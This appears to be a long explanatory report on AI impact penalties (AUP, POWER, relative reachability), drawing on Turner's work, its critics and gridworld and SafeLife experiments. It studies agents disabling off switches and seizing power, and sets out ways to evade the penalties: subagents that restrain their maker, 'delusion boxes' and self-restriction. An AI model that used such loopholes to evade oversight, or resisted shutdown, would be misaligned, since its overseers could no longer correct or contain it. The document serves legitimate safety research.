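Another commenter on TurnTrout's post imagined an agent that can seize control in 100 steps, where seizing control is the first part of the best plan for every goal. Each step of the takeover then brings every goal one step closer. With γ at 0.996 and λ at 0.5, the agent loses about 0.002 points per step, or 0.2 points in total, which is less than the robot in the earlier example would lose for breaking a vase.

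### Staying ready for another task

AUP began as a way to keep an agent useful after its designers made a mistake. Turner and colleagues describe specification as a repeated game in which designers write a reward, watch what the agent does and then correct the reward. Meanwhile, the agent should stay able to pursue the right goal, even though it doesn't know what that goal is.

In his thesis, Turner worked out what an agent should do in a simple version of this game. At each step there is a probability p that the agent learns its real objective. Until then, it does best by maximising

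R̄(s) − (p / (1 − p)) · E[V*(b) − V*(s)]

R̄(s) is the average reward for state s over all the objectives the agent might have. V*(s) is the most reward the agent could get from s under one of those objectives, b is the state a baseline policy would have led to by now, and E is the average over the objectives. The fraction p/(1 − p) replaces λ, so the designer can calculate the weight from how soon a correction is likely. If p is 0.1, the weight is 0.11, and if p is 0.5, the weight is 1.

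This formula doesn't take the absolute value of the difference, so a gain in ability, which makes the difference negative, adds to the agent's reward. Being ready for an unknown goal is therefore a reason to preserve options and even to acquire more of them. Penalising gains needs a separate justification, which is that a real agent might use its extra ability to prevent the real objective from arriving. The agent in this game can't do that.

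Krakovna and colleagues started from a similar idea in 2020 when they gave agents extra reward for staying able to do future tasks. For example, an agent that breaks a vase while fetching a box can't later put flowers in the vase. In the basic form of this future-tasks method, the reward for each possible task is γᴺ, where N is the number of steps the task would take from the current state, and the method averages these rewards over all the tasks.

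The basic form would have an agent in the sushi restaurant take the dish away from the person so that later tasks involving the sushi stay possible. Krakovna and colleagues therefore compared the agent with an imaginary one that had followed the baseline policy, and gave credit only when both had finished the task. The credit depends on the slower agent. If the imaginary agent needs three steps, the credit is γ⁵ when the real agent needs five and γ³ when it needs only one. If the imaginary agent can't do the task at all, as when the person has eaten the sushi, the real agent gets no credit. In a world without randomness, this gives the same incentives as relative reachability, so an agent loses by destroying options and gains nothing by acquiring more than the baseline offers.

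The imaginary agent starts from the beginning of the episode, not from the previous step as in AUP. The example given to explain this choice is a robot that opens the front door to go to a shop. If it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase. AUP with simulated waiting penalises the robot for opening the door, but once the door is open, the vase will break if the robot does nothing. The robot therefore receives no further penalty for leaving the door open, but is penalised for closing it because that would save the vase.

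Daniel Filan, host of the podcast AXRP, put this example to Turner. Turner said that when he chose the stepwise baseline, he was thinking of how people react if an agent does something they don't like, and he hoped the penalty would take their reaction into account. But the baseline treats a person's response the same as a gust of wind, and he didn't know of a clean way to separate them. If the baseline instead starts from the beginning of the episode, the agent may undo its good effects, as when it puts a rescued vase back on the belt.

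### Averaging over many goals

Turner told AXRP that when he wrote the AUP paper, he could not formally explain why preserving an agent's ability to pursue random goals should protect the goals people care about. He had an intuition that different abilities tend to increase or decrease together. For example, an agent that has been destroyed can't pursue any goal, and a faster one can pursue most goals better. He wrote *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* partly to find out why.

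In that paper, Turner's team defined power as the ability to achieve a range of goals, and wrote the resulting quantity in capitals:

POWER(s) = ((1 − γ) / γ) · E[V*_R(s) − R(s)]

V*_R(s) is the attainable utility of state s for reward function R, and E is the average over the designer's chosen distribution of reward functions. The formula subtracts R(s), the reward for the current state, because the agent can't control it. Future rewards are weighted by γ, γ², γ³ and so on, which add up to γ/(1 − γ). Multiplying by the inverse, (1 − γ)/γ, turns the total into an average reward per step, which stays finite as γ approaches 1.

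Suppose the agent can move in one step to any of k final states and has to stay in the one it picks. The designer draws the reward for each state independently and uniformly from 0 to 1. The agent picks the highest, so its POWER is the average of the largest of k draws. The probability that all k draws fall below some value x is xᵏ, and from this the average works out as

POWER = k / (k + 1)

In the same situation, empowerment is log₂ k. The robot with the water tank shows how far the two can differ, if each pattern of wet and dry machines counts as a final state:

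| What the robot can do | Outcomes | Empowerment | POWER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wet nothing | 1 | 0 bits | 0.500 |
| Wet any one machine, or none | 9 | 3.17 bits | 0.900 |
| Wet any selection of the eight machines | 256 | 8 bits | 0.996 |

Doubling the number of outcomes always adds 1 bit of empowerment. It adds 0.167 to POWER when going from one outcome to two, but only 0.005 when going from 100 to 200. With these random rewards, a penalty on POWER would be almost as large for a robot that can wet one machine as for one that can wet all eight.

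POWER never exceeds the average value of the best state in the world, and it reaches that limit if the agent can get to any state in one step and stay there. Empowerment has a similar upper limit, but an agent can come very close to the limit on POWER without complete freedom.

### Two buildings with the same empowerment

POWER gives more sensible answers than empowerment in the cases that *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* uses to criticise it, and Turner repeats the comparison in an appendix to his thesis. One case is the shuttle whose empowerment alternates between 1 bit and 0 bits. From the station, it can visit the better of its two platforms on every odd step and must be back at the station on every even one. With uniform random rewards, its POWER is

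(2/3 + γ/2) / (1 + γ)

This is about 0.588 when γ is 0.9, and it settles at 7/12, or 0.583, as γ approaches 1.

The other case is the pair of buildings in which a robot enters one of two rooms and then one of two courtyards, but now the robot has to stay in the courtyard it enters. Only the second building lets the robot reach either courtyard from either room, yet empowerment at the entrance is the same in both buildings at every horizon.

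Suppose the robot gets a reward in the left-hand room and another in the right-hand courtyard. It can collect both in the second building, but has to give one up in the first, where the left-hand room leads only to the left-hand courtyard. POWER reflects this difference because it adds up rewards along the whole path.

With uniform random rewards, the POWER at the entrance to the second building is 2/3 at any discount factor γ, since the robot can choose the better room and the better courtyard separately. In the first building, it is about 0.617 when γ is 0.5 and 0.651 when γ is 0.9. It rises to 2/3 as γ approaches 1, because the robot spends one step in the room and the rest of its time in the courtyard, so the choice of room hardly matters to a very patient agent.

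This patience also makes POWER insensitive to some positions that an influence penalty should discourage. Turner's team proved that if an agent can move between two states in one step in either direction, and rewards lie between 0 and 1, the two states' POWER differs by at most 1 − γ. With γ at 0.99, a robot with a full tank has nearly the same POWER just outside the machine room as just inside it. A smaller γ would allow a larger difference, but POWER would then not reflect dangers further off, which is the same drawback the horizon has for empowerment.

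Higher POWER doesn't always make a position more attractive. Turner's thesis gives an example with two routes, one leading to a position from which the agent can reach three final outcomes, and the other to a position from which it can reach only two of them. With uniform random rewards, the positions have POWER 3/4 and 2/3 respectively. But the first route is best for only a third of reward functions, because it is a detour on the way to the two shared outcomes. This is a minor problem for an influence penalty, which is supposed to measure what the agent could do, not what it is likely to choose.

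### Which goals should count?

POWER depends on the distribution of reward functions used to calculate it. *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* gives the example of a distribution that contains only a reward for being switched off, in which case being switched off has the greatest possible POWER. Turner's team avoided relying on one distribution by proving results that hold for most ways of reassigning rewards among the states. That is enough for a theorem about tendencies, but a penalty has to be an actual number, so its designer must choose a distribution.

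Uniform random rewards don't solve the problem of the power button and the twenty lamps. The button offers two outcomes and the lamps about a million, so POWER is 0.667 at the button and almost 1 at the lamps. An agent penalised for POWER would still prefer to work beside the button. The designer could correct this with goals that depend on how many houses have electricity, but would then have to decide how much a house counts compared with a lamp, which replaces the choice of units with a choice of goals.

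A large world makes uniform random rewards less useful in another way. In the room with eight cells and one vase, breaking the vase reduces the number of reachable states from 16 to 8. With γ close to 1, POWER falls from 16/17 to 8/9, a loss of about 0.05. If the room is part of a larger building where the robot can initially reach 1,600 states, breaking the vase still halves that number, but POWER falls by only 0.0006. With goals specifically about the vase, the measured loss would be the same in both cases.

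Turner and colleagues expect that a few auxiliary rewards loosely related to the job would work well in practice. If designers have already trained a robot to handle vases and to clean, they can reuse what it learned as auxiliary values when they give it a more ambitious task. The penalty then covers anything that affects vases or cleanliness, and nobody has to list the ways to damage them. This is a sensible compromise, but it relies on some of the information about human preferences that a general measure was supposed to make unnecessary. One commenter on TurnTrout's post doubted that any impact measure could avoid depending on human values, rule out every catastrophic plan and still leave the agent able to do useful work.

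### Who could actually win the lottery?

Attainable utility assumes that the agent acts optimally. Turner notes in his thesis that some policy has you buy the winning lottery ticket, but it would be strange to say that you have the power to win. A similar problem arises when an agent has an enormous number of possible actions and only two of them lead to especially valuable states. POWER treats those states as within the agent's reach, even if finding the right actions by trial and error would take longer than the age of the universe.

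He therefore defined another version, which uses the best policy the agent knows instead of the best possible one. His example has five final states, two of which are almost impossible to find. With uniform random rewards, the agent's POWER is 1/2 while it acts at random, 3/4 once it can reach the three easy states and 5/6 once it has found all five. So an agent can gain power by learning, without moving or acquiring anything.

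Neither version is entirely satisfactory for a penalty. The one based on perfect play includes abilities the agent will never have. The one based on what the agent knows leaves out what it may soon discover, such as the effect of a lever it hasn't tried. Like a half-trained decoder for empowerment, a half-trained value function can make an agent look less capable than it is. AUP subtracts one estimate from another, so its errors can be in either direction. If training has improved one estimate more than the other, the agent can appear to have gained or lost an ability when nothing has happened.

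AUP takes less computation than relative reachability because it needs one value function for each auxiliary reward instead of a figure for every pair of states. The agent can learn these functions while it learns its task, and Turner and colleagues proved that the estimates eventually converge to the correct values. The proof covers only finite worlds where the agent keeps trying every action in every state, which is undesirable in practice because a robot would have to keep trying harmful actions, such as breaking vases.

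### The agent's abilities and other people's

All these measures depend on what the *agent* could achieve, but side effects matter because of what they do to people. In his 2018 post, TurnTrout considered using the goals that humanity could attain but decided this was "pretty complicated". Filan raised the point again on AXRP, observing that a broken vase is bad because its owner can no longer put it on the table, not because the robot can't.

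Turner answered that the two are connected. If people can still correct a robot, and it can still do what they want, its ability to pursue their goals sets a limit on how much they have lost. He added that the connection doesn't always hold. For example, a robot might be able to consume more coffee per minute than a person. Measuring people's abilities directly would require describing everything they can do, and he didn't know how to do that.

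The connection fails most clearly when the robot can do something that the people around it can't. Suppose a robot changes the code on someone's front door while they are out. The robot has the new code, so it can open the door or change the code back at any time. It can still reach every state it could reach before, with at most a step or two more, so with γ near 1 its penalty under AUP is close to zero, even though the owner is locked out of the house.

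*Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* acknowledges a similar gap in the theory. The paper suggests that an agent accumulating resources would often do so at other agents' expense, but it gives no formal account of "if, when, or why" seeking POWER tends to disempower others.

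## Can an agent do its task while being penalised only for gaining power?

In 2020, Turner revised AUP for an AI far more capable than its builders. He wanted the AI to pursue its task without becoming better able to do so. If his catastrophic convergence conjecture is true, an AI with no incentive to gain power has no incentive to cause a catastrophe. He therefore set aside ordinary side effects, such as broken vases, and tried to penalise only gains in power.

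He began with the published formula and used survival as its only auxiliary reward, giving 1 point for every step the agent stays on. An agent with more resources, or one that nobody can switch off, can expect to survive longer, so the value of this reward is a fair proxy for power. The reward also requires no information about what people want.

### Four changes to the formula

A very capable agent might gain power without raising its measured chance of survival. Turner imagined an agent that builds a machine to monitor it. Whenever the agent starts to pursue survival as its goal, the machine intervenes and limits its chance of survival to what it was before. The measured chance therefore stays constant however much power the agent gains. He called such a device a "delusion box".

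His first change was to use the agent's own task reward, R, as the auxiliary reward. He reasoned that an agent seeks power because power helps it earn R, so penalising any increase in its ability to earn R should remove the motive. The agent is trained on R minus a penalty that is never negative, so the most it can earn is no more than it could earn from R alone. Limiting its ability to earn R therefore also limits its ability to earn the reward it is trained on.

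This creates a new problem because Q, the value that AUP compares, includes the reward for the action itself, so AUP would penalise the agent for earning any reward. Turner's second change was to leave out the immediate reward and compare only what the agent could earn afterwards. An agent that makes a paperclip then keeps the full reward for it, as long as making it doesn't put the agent in a better position to make the next one. Evan Hubinger, another AI safety researcher, pointed out that this is safe only if it is safe for an agent to take as much reward as it can in a single step.

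The third change is to how the penalty is scaled. AUP divides the penalty by what the agent could earn after doing nothing, which grows with the agent's power, so a more powerful agent is penalised less for the same gain. Turner thought it should be penalised more. In his view, an agent might get from 50% to 90% of the maximum reward by being more useful to its designers and taking basic security precautions, but going from 90% to 99% would probably mean taking power from people. The measured gains may also be tiny. For example, a superintelligence locked in a box would probably expect to get out, so the box hardly reduces what it could earn, and escaping would add little. Turner therefore divided by the *disadvantage of inaction*, which is how much the agent loses by doing nothing for one step. When that loss is small, even small gains produce a large penalty.

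Finally, he stopped penalising losses. Many cautious plans involve giving up some ability to earn R, and an agent that is trying to earn R has little reason to throw that ability away. The result is

total reward = R(s, a) − λ · max(E[V\*(s′)] − E[V\*(s″)], 0) / (V\*(s) − Q\*(s, ∅))

V\*(s) is the most reward the agent could expect to collect from state s. The state after action a is s′, the state after doing nothing (a no-op) is s″, and E is the average over the states that might result. If the denominator is zero because doing nothing is already the best option, the agent does nothing.

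### The factory manager

In a small example, an agent runs a factory. At each step it can make paperclips for 0.1 points, expand the factory for no points, or do nothing. Once the factory has been expanded, making paperclips earns 1 point per step. The discount factor γ is 0.9.

The expanded factory is worth 10 points, since 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 and so on add up to 10. The best plan in the small factory is to expand at once, which is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9. Doing nothing first is worth 0.9 × 9 = 8.1, so the disadvantage of inaction is 0.9. The penalties are:

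- **Making paperclips:** 0, because the agent still has the small factory, as it would have after doing nothing.
- **Expanding:** λ × (10 − 9) / 0.9, or 1.11λ.

If the agent never expands, it earns 1 point. If it expands first, it earns 9 − 1.11λ. It therefore leaves the factory alone when λ is above 7.2, and λ has no upper limit because ordinary work incurs no penalty. This is what Turner wanted. The threshold depends on how patient the agent is, however. With γ at 0.99, the designer would need λ above 88, because the agent counts the benefits of expansion over a longer period but is penalised only once.

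Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, didn't know what it could mean to optimise for something without becoming more able to optimise for it. The closest he could get was an agent that takes whatever reward it can get immediately, which would be useless. Turner replied that a factory owner can tell a manager to make a lot of paperclips this month, but threaten to fire him if he adds capacity or upgrades the machines. The manager can still plan ahead and prevent problems. Turner also contrasted simply making ten paperclips a day with taking over the planet and controlling a conglomerate that could make millions but still makes only ten a day.

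Shah replied that the instruction is clear only because it names two forbidden acts that people already understand. He asked whether the manager may repair a broken machine, buy a second factory, make the staff work longer hours or find better steel that reduces the defect rate. He could not say which of these count as adding capacity, and found it even harder to say what it would mean to work on curing cancer without becoming more able to cure it. Turner called these good questions and left them for later. Each of these changes to the factory raises what it could earn compared with doing nothing, so the equation would penalise them all, even the repair, along with the takeover.

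The factory example shows another difficulty that Shah raised. Expansion multiplies the agent's output by ten, yet its attainable utility rises only from 9 to 10, because the 9 already assumes that it will expand. A perfect planner in a predictable world never learns anything that changes its estimate of the utility it can attain, so by its own estimate it never gains power. Turner agreed, and added that the same is true on average when the world is random. This made him more pessimistic about finding a clean definition of gaining power. He suspected that when people say someone has gained power, they are thinking of opportunities that a person of roughly ordinary intelligence could notice and use.

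### A penalty for every useful step

The factory is a favourable case because the agent can earn reward without preparing for it, whereas most jobs need preparation. One example is the earlier robot, which delivers a box in four steps and earns 1 point on the last. At the start, its attainable utility is 0.729. One step forward raises this to 0.81, while doing nothing leaves it at 0.729 and loses the robot 0.073. The penalty for the step is λ × 0.081 / 0.073, or 1.11λ, the same as for expanding the factory.

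The second and third steps incur the same penalty. The fourth incurs none, because collecting the reward uses up the opportunity. After discounting, delivering the box returns 0.729 − 3.01λ, so the robot doesn't move if λ is above 0.24. Yet walking across a room would not have given it any power in the usual sense. If a designer needs λ above 7.2 to stop another agent from expanding its factory, the same setting would also stop this robot from delivering its box.

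Shah found the general reason. If the reward depends only on the state, every step of the best plan incurs a penalty of λ/γ, whatever the step is. He concluded that the penalties would add up to infinity, so the agent could never follow its best plan indefinitely, but he left out the discount on later penalties. With the discount, the total is at most λ/(γ(1 − γ)), or 11.1λ when γ is 0.9. He is still right in his main complaint that the penalty doesn't depend on whether the best plan gains power, as it should.

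This also weakens Turner's argument that designers can safely start with a high λ and lower it. The argument assumes that a catastrophic plan incurs a much larger penalty than a useful one. Under this equation, the penalty for a step can't exceed λ/γ if the step earns at least as much immediate reward as doing nothing. A takeover can therefore incur ten times the penalty of a delivery only if it takes many more steps.

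Shah also tried a version with a constant denominator. He assumed a predictable world in which doing nothing changes nothing, and an agent that never does worse than it would by doing nothing. The penalties for successive gains then combine into a penalty on the *level* of attainable utility, equal to a constant times V\*(s). With a denominator of 1, that constant is λ(1 − γ)/γ. The agent is therefore penalised for being in a state in proportion to how good that state is for its task. Shah thought this looked less like a measure of power than like *satisficing*, in which an agent settles for a good enough result, or *quantilisation*, in which it picks at random from the better plans instead of taking the best. He said he would rather use one of those because they are simpler.

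### The off-switch check

Turner tested the equation in a small gridworld where an agent has to reach a goal square. The agent shuts down after two turns, too soon to reach the goal, unless it first disables its off switch.

With the original formula and no simulated waiting, the agent disabled the switch and finished the level for every λ up to 1. Its only substantial penalty came from reaching the goal, which ends the level. With the new equation, the agent disabled the switch only when λ was 0.125 or less. It was now penalised for following the best plan to the goal, but no longer for reaching it.

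The improvement is real, but it may not reflect any sensitivity to the off switch. A route of about eight steps, each penalised by roughly λ, would produce a threshold of one eighth, because at that value the penalties would add up to the 1-point reward. If so, an agent with λ at 0.2 would also refuse to walk to a goal the same distance away when no switch was involved. This gridworld can't show which explanation is right, because the task has no harmless solution. Turner presented the result as a sanity check and left open whether the equation would produce mild plans in richer environments.

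### Strawberries and vases

Krakovna objected strongly to the proposal. She expected random auxiliary rewards to cover many of the outcomes people care about, whereas the agent's own reward covers only what the designer wrote down. If that reward captured what people wanted, they wouldn't need a penalty. She concluded that the new version could not avoid side effects even in principle.

The robot with the vase in its path shows why. Breaking the vase doesn't affect how much reward the robot can earn, so it incurs no penalty. Going straight returns 0.729 − 3.01λ, while going around returns 0.590 − 3.44λ. The penalty for going around is larger because that route has one more step that brings the robot closer to its goal. Whatever λ is, the robot either breaks the vase or stays where it is.

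An experiment in SafeLife, a large simulated world of living patterns that agents can easily destroy, provides some evidence too. Turner's team used the task reward as the auxiliary reward, and the agents caused about as many side effects as agents with no penalty. The experiment used the older formula and did not include all of Turner's later changes, but none of them gives an agent a reason to protect the patterns.

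Turner replied that he had designed the equation for a different problem. In SafeLife, the agent has no people to take power from, so the conjecture doesn't apply. He had started with power-seeking because, he argued, designers who can't control it alone can't control it and small side effects together. Shah doubted that the equation would protect people even from losing power. It limits an AI's ability to pursue its own goal, which would protect people's ability to pursue theirs only if an AI with little power left them about as capable as they would have been without the AI. He didn't believe a penalty on the AI's own reward would achieve this unless it was strong enough to stop the AI from doing anything.

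Krakovna suspected that the equation would produce only two kinds of behaviour, full optimisation when λ is low and idleness when it is high. She proposed a test, based on a problem posed by the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky. In his version, an AI has to put two strawberries, identical down to the cellular level, on a plate and do nothing else. Krakovna's environment would have three possible outcomes:

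1. The agent puts a strawberry on a plate without taking over the world.
2. It puts a strawberry on a plate and takes over the world.
3. It does nothing.

To pass, the agent has to choose the first outcome at some value of λ, instead of switching directly from the second to the third.

A simple calculation suggests that the result depends on how the plans overlap. Suppose the modest plan takes three steps and succeeds half the time, while the takeover plan takes five steps and always succeeds. Success earns 1 point on the last step, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. Without a penalty, the expected return is 0.405 for the modest plan and 0.656 for the takeover plan.

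| Set-up | Takes over | Modest plan | Does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| The plans share no steps | λ below 0.066 | λ above 0.066 | Never |
| Both plans start with the same two steps | λ below 0.147 | λ from 0.147 to 0.192 | λ above 0.192 |
| The same, but the modest plan succeeds 40% of the time | λ below 0.172 | Never | λ above 0.172 |

When the plans share no steps, the modest plan doesn't bring the agent any closer to its best plan, the takeover, so it incurs no penalty and the agent passes the test easily. If both plans start with fetching the strawberry and some tools, those steps bring the takeover closer and are penalised, which leaves only a narrow range of suitable values. In the last case no value is suitable, and the agent behaves as Krakovna feared. Money, tools and information would help with most jobs and most takeovers, so overlap seems likely in practice.

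Another reader worried about the denominator. If the best available action is enormously valuable, doing nothing has a large disadvantage, and the penalty for a moderately ambitious action becomes small. An agent might therefore set up a chance to start colonising distant galaxies, then pass it up and take control of the Milky Way with a reduced penalty. Turner answered that designers can limit rewards to between 0 and 1, and that a reasonable plan would probably earn at least 20% of the maximum, which leaves less room for such tricks. He wasn't sure what would happen if reasonable plans earned much less.

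### A successor that waits one turn

The most serious loophole involves a *subagent*, a second agent that the first builds to act for it. A commenter named Ofer noticed the loophole, and Stuart Armstrong, who had worked with Levinstein on one of the earlier change penalties, described it in detail.

Suppose an agent needs three turns to build a subagent, which will then earn 1 point per turn for the task, worth 10 points from the moment it starts. The agent writes the subagent's program first. Under this program, the subagent must spend its first turn restraining the agent before starting work if it is finished on time, but it starts work immediately if it is finished one turn late.

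1. If the agent keeps building, the subagent is ready after three turns, loses one turn to restraining the agent and starts earning after four. This is worth 10 × 0.9⁴, or 6.56 points.
2. If the agent pauses for a turn, the subagent is ready after four turns and starts earning straight away. This is also worth 6.56 points.
3. The penalty depends on the difference between these values, which is zero. The same is true on the second and third turns of building.
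4. Once the subagent exists, the agent does nothing for ever. Its action is now the no-op itself, so there is nothing to compare and the penalty stays at zero.

Meanwhile, the subagent pursues the task without penalty. It can take over whatever it finds useful, and the agent still collects the reward because R depends on the state of the world and not on who brought it about.

Turner's denominator makes the trick slightly harder. If building the subagent is the best plan and pausing is equally good, the disadvantage of inaction is also zero, and in that case the rule is that the agent does nothing. The trick therefore works only if some other action is slightly better than both at each turn. Armstrong assumed only that building the subagent was *close* to the best plan, so such an action could exist.

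Turner had expected that using the agent's own reward would prevent this. He argued that the subagent would have to hold down the agent's ability to earn R to keep the penalty at zero, which would defeat the purpose of building the subagent. A reader pointed out that this was wrong because the formula compares only the *agent's* actions. The subagent can cripple the agent so that all the agent's actions have the same result, then pursue R as effectively as possible.

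### The teleporter and the boulder

Armstrong also showed that subagents can defeat the original AUP. In *Appendix* (2020), a post about how a subagent could become powerful, he describes a robot in a long corridor that earns its reward when a robot presses a blue button at the far end. Alcoves along the wall contain teleporters. A robot that enters one can teleport anywhere from then on, which represents becoming very powerful. The auxiliary reward is 1 point for standing on a red button that a robot can reach only by teleporting, so its discounted value depends on how far the robot is from a teleporter. With γ at 0.9, that value is 0.81 from one move away, 0.729 from two and 0.656 from three.

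With a high enough λ, the penalty works as intended, and the robot zigzags down the corridor, always staying two moves from the nearest alcove. But if parts for a subagent are nearby, the robot can assemble one without changing its own distance from a teleporter. It then does nothing forever, while the subagent walks into an alcove and teleports to the blue button. This is the better plan whenever building the subagent saves at least three turns of walking.

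The obvious remedy is to simulate a period of waiting before comparing the values, to see what the subagent does next. *Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures* reports that this partly works. It has much the same effect as comparing the world with one in which the agent did nothing from the moment it built the subagent. The penalty then restrains the subagent somewhat, but it applies to actually raising the auxiliary rewards instead of having the power to raise them. This is roughly the effect of Armstrong and Levinstein's older change penalty, which tracks a very long list of facts about the world. The subagent can hold any amount of power as long as it doesn't use it in ways that affect the auxiliary rewards.

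Comparing the agent's power with what it would have had after doing nothing from the start has the same weakness. *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated* (2020) describes a robot that starts eight moves from a red button and is penalised whenever it could reach the button in fewer. The short route to its goal passes close to the button, so the robot has to take a long corridor to avoid the penalty. A subagent can take the short route. Even when the subagent is beside the button, the robot itself is still eight moves away, so its measured power hasn't changed.

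This requires the robot to give up control of the subagent, because only an obedient subagent adds to the robot's measured power. If the robot could shout "go south" and have the subagent obey, it could get the button pressed in a single turn, and the penalty would apply.

Armstrong objects that to include the subagent's abilities in the measure, a designer would first have to define a subagent. The robot could get a similar result by setting a boulder rolling toward the goal. It makes no sense to ask what would happen if the boulder decided to turn south. But a subagent with a fixed program can't turn south either, so it is hard to write a definition that includes the subagent but not the boulder.

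### Tying one's own hands

Armstrong concluded that subagents are only the clearest example of a broader problem. The penalty depends on what the agent could do in future, so the agent can lower it by restricting its own future actions. In his gridworld, a robot that can stop itself from turning while it walks can go straight past the red button without penalty, because it can no longer turn toward the button. Turner's delusion box is another case, in which the agent installs something that would hold it back if it pursued the measured goal, then pursues a different goal.

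A penalty on empowerment has the same weakness, because a subagent that ignores its maker adds nothing to the maker's empowerment.

Armstrong found that the loophole lets an agent become stronger than the penalty should allow, but not weaker. Suppose the robot has to give its only pair of legs to the subagent. It can no longer reach the red button, so its measured power falls to zero, and a penalty on losses applies. The robot can avoid that penalty only if the subagent will still press the button when ordered to, which preserves the ability the penalty was meant to protect.

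Subagents weaken influence penalties in particular. Relative reachability penalises only losses, so it still works with subagents if the baseline is inaction from the start. With a stepwise baseline, it fails like the others, because an agent that does nothing incurs no penalty. AUP also penalises gains, and a subagent largely removes that part of the penalty. Turner's final equation penalises only gains, so a subagent removes most of its penalty.

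### Attempts at repair

Turner accepted most of this. In the discussion of *Appendix*, he called the gap between an agent's measured power and its actual power the main open problem in impact measurement. He basically agreed with Armstrong's diagnosis that an agent can redefine its measured power by restricting itself. He didn't consider his final equation safe for a very capable AI, and thought it somewhat more likely than not that the problem has no clean solution.

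Turner and Armstrong disagreed about what to expect from further work. Turner wrote that people had often declared AUP doomed, and that each time the problem turned out to be a design choice he could fix. Citing Laplace's rule of succession, which estimates the chance of an event from how often it has happened before, he said he would be surprised if this problem were the fatal one. Armstrong applied the same rule to his own record of finding a flaw in every proposed impact measure. Turner's four fixes support his side to some extent, but Ofer's loophole survived all four. Turner acknowledged that this was evidence, though not strong evidence, of a harder problem.

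One reader suggested replacing the no-op with a random action, or with the average result of acting at random. An agent that had built a subagent could no longer bring its penalty to zero by standing still. It would have to accept a large penalty or let random orders reach the subagent. But the same reader soon found that an agent with many possible actions can get around this by making nearly all of them mean "carry on", so that a random action has the same effect as the intended one.

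Another suggestion was to drop the comparison with doing nothing and penalise the agent for whatever it could achieve. A commenter on *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated* expected this to give the agent a reason to stop people from becoming too good at the measured goal, since capable people nearby would raise what it could achieve. He thought the underlying problem was that the penalty treats people and subagents alike. Similarly, when a child breaks a vase, how far the parents are responsible depends on details such as the child's age. He doubted that a short formula could replace such judgements in a complicated world.

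Turner was also interested in changing the future behaviour that the penalty assumes. AUP measures how well the agent could achieve an auxiliary goal with no limit on its impact. A designer could instead measure how well it could achieve the goal while keeping its impact low. Turner thought this worth testing but worried about the extra computation, since every imagined plan would need its own penalty.

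*Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* (Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli, 2022) defines what a penalty on side effects should accomplish by using an *assistance game*, in which the agent is uncertain which objective it should pursue. The 2020 equation, by contrast, measures the agent's power only by the one objective it already has.

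## What have experiments with trained agents found?

Nobody seems to have published a test of the simplest influence penalty, in which an agent trains on its task reward minus its empowerment. Researchers have tested AUP, which penalises changes in what the agent could achieve, and a few penalties based on other definitions of power. More recent work on language models measures influence but doesn't penalise it.

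### Five small gridworlds

Turner and colleagues first tested AUP in 2019 on five gridworlds, each with a few dozen states and one way to do damage. In most of them the agent earned 1 point for reaching a goal square. If it caused the side effect, the researchers took 2 points off a score that the agent never saw. The five side effects were:

- **Crate:** pushing a crate into a corner, where it stays for good.
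- **Person:** bumping into someone who is pacing across the room.
- **Off switch:** disabling the switch that would otherwise shut the agent down.
- **Vase:** rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt, then putting it back.
- **Pallet:** stopping a pallet on its way to a person.

The agent had 30 auxiliary rewards. Each gave every state a random value between 0 and 1, so the rewards contained no information about crates or people. The agent spent 6,000 practice episodes learning how well it could pursue them. The main version of AUP then planned its moves with a perfect model of the level and simulated several steps of waiting before it compared the values. The other versions each changed one part of this design.

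| Agent | Crate | Person | Off switch | Vase | Pallet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| AUP | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| AUP without a model to plan with | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| AUP, compared with the starting state | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| AUP, compared with inaction from the start | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass |
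| AUP, penalising losses only | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Relative reachability | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail | Pass |

The agent trained with relative reachability disabled the off switch because that penalty counts only losses, and it put the vase back because the penalty's baseline is inaction from the start. Versions of AUP that shared one of these features failed the corresponding level. Turner and colleagues attributed AUP's better result to its baseline and its penalty on gains, and expected relative reachability to pass all five levels with the same two features. The comparison is not evidence that measuring goals prevents more damage than measuring states.

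The most surprising result was that the agent needed only about five random auxiliary rewards in the crate level. If attainable utilities for different goals were unrelated, it would have needed a huge number of random rewards before one happened to protect the crate.

These levels are better tests of a change penalty than of an influence penalty. Only the off-switch level gives the agent a chance to gain influence, and the agent passes by letting itself be shut down before it reaches the goal. No level tests whether an agent can finish a job while declining power it doesn't need.

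### SafeLife

*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) applied AUP to SafeLife, a set of much larger worlds based on Conway's Game of Life. Each cell of the grid comes to life, survives or dies depending on how many of its neighbours are alive, so small disturbances can spread in ways that are hard to predict. The agent earns reward for building grey patterns in marked areas or for removing red ones. Green patterns don't affect the reward, and the side-effect score measures how far they end up from where they would have been without the agent.

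With billions of states, an agent would take far too long to learn to pursue rewards assigned at random to each state. The researchers instead let the agent move at random for 100,000 steps and trained a neural network to compress each view of the world into a single number. They used that number as the only auxiliary reward. They did not choose it for its meaning, and it may not have had one that a person would recognise. The agent spent the next million steps learning to pursue this reward, then trained on its real task for 3.9 million steps while the penalty weight λ rose from 0.001 to 0.1.

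The table compares the result with an agent trained by the same algorithm without a penalty.

| Task | Side effects, relative to no penalty | Task reward |
|---|---|---|
| Building, few green patterns | 28% | Slightly higher |
| Removing red patterns | About 75% | About the same |
| Building, more green patterns | 63% | Lower |
| Building, with new cells appearing at random | 39% | 11% higher |

AUP did worst on the third task. It earned less than the unpenalised agent even with an extra million steps of training, and its episodes lasted about 780 steps instead of 472.

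The researchers also trained an agent with a simple change penalty, based on how many cells differed from the start. Where cells didn't change by themselves, this agent protected the green patterns at least as well as AUP. It caused less damage than AUP on the second and third tasks, though it earned less reward. On the fourth task, where cells do change by themselves, it wandered about and usually earned nothing, which is the fault that theory predicts for a starting-state baseline.

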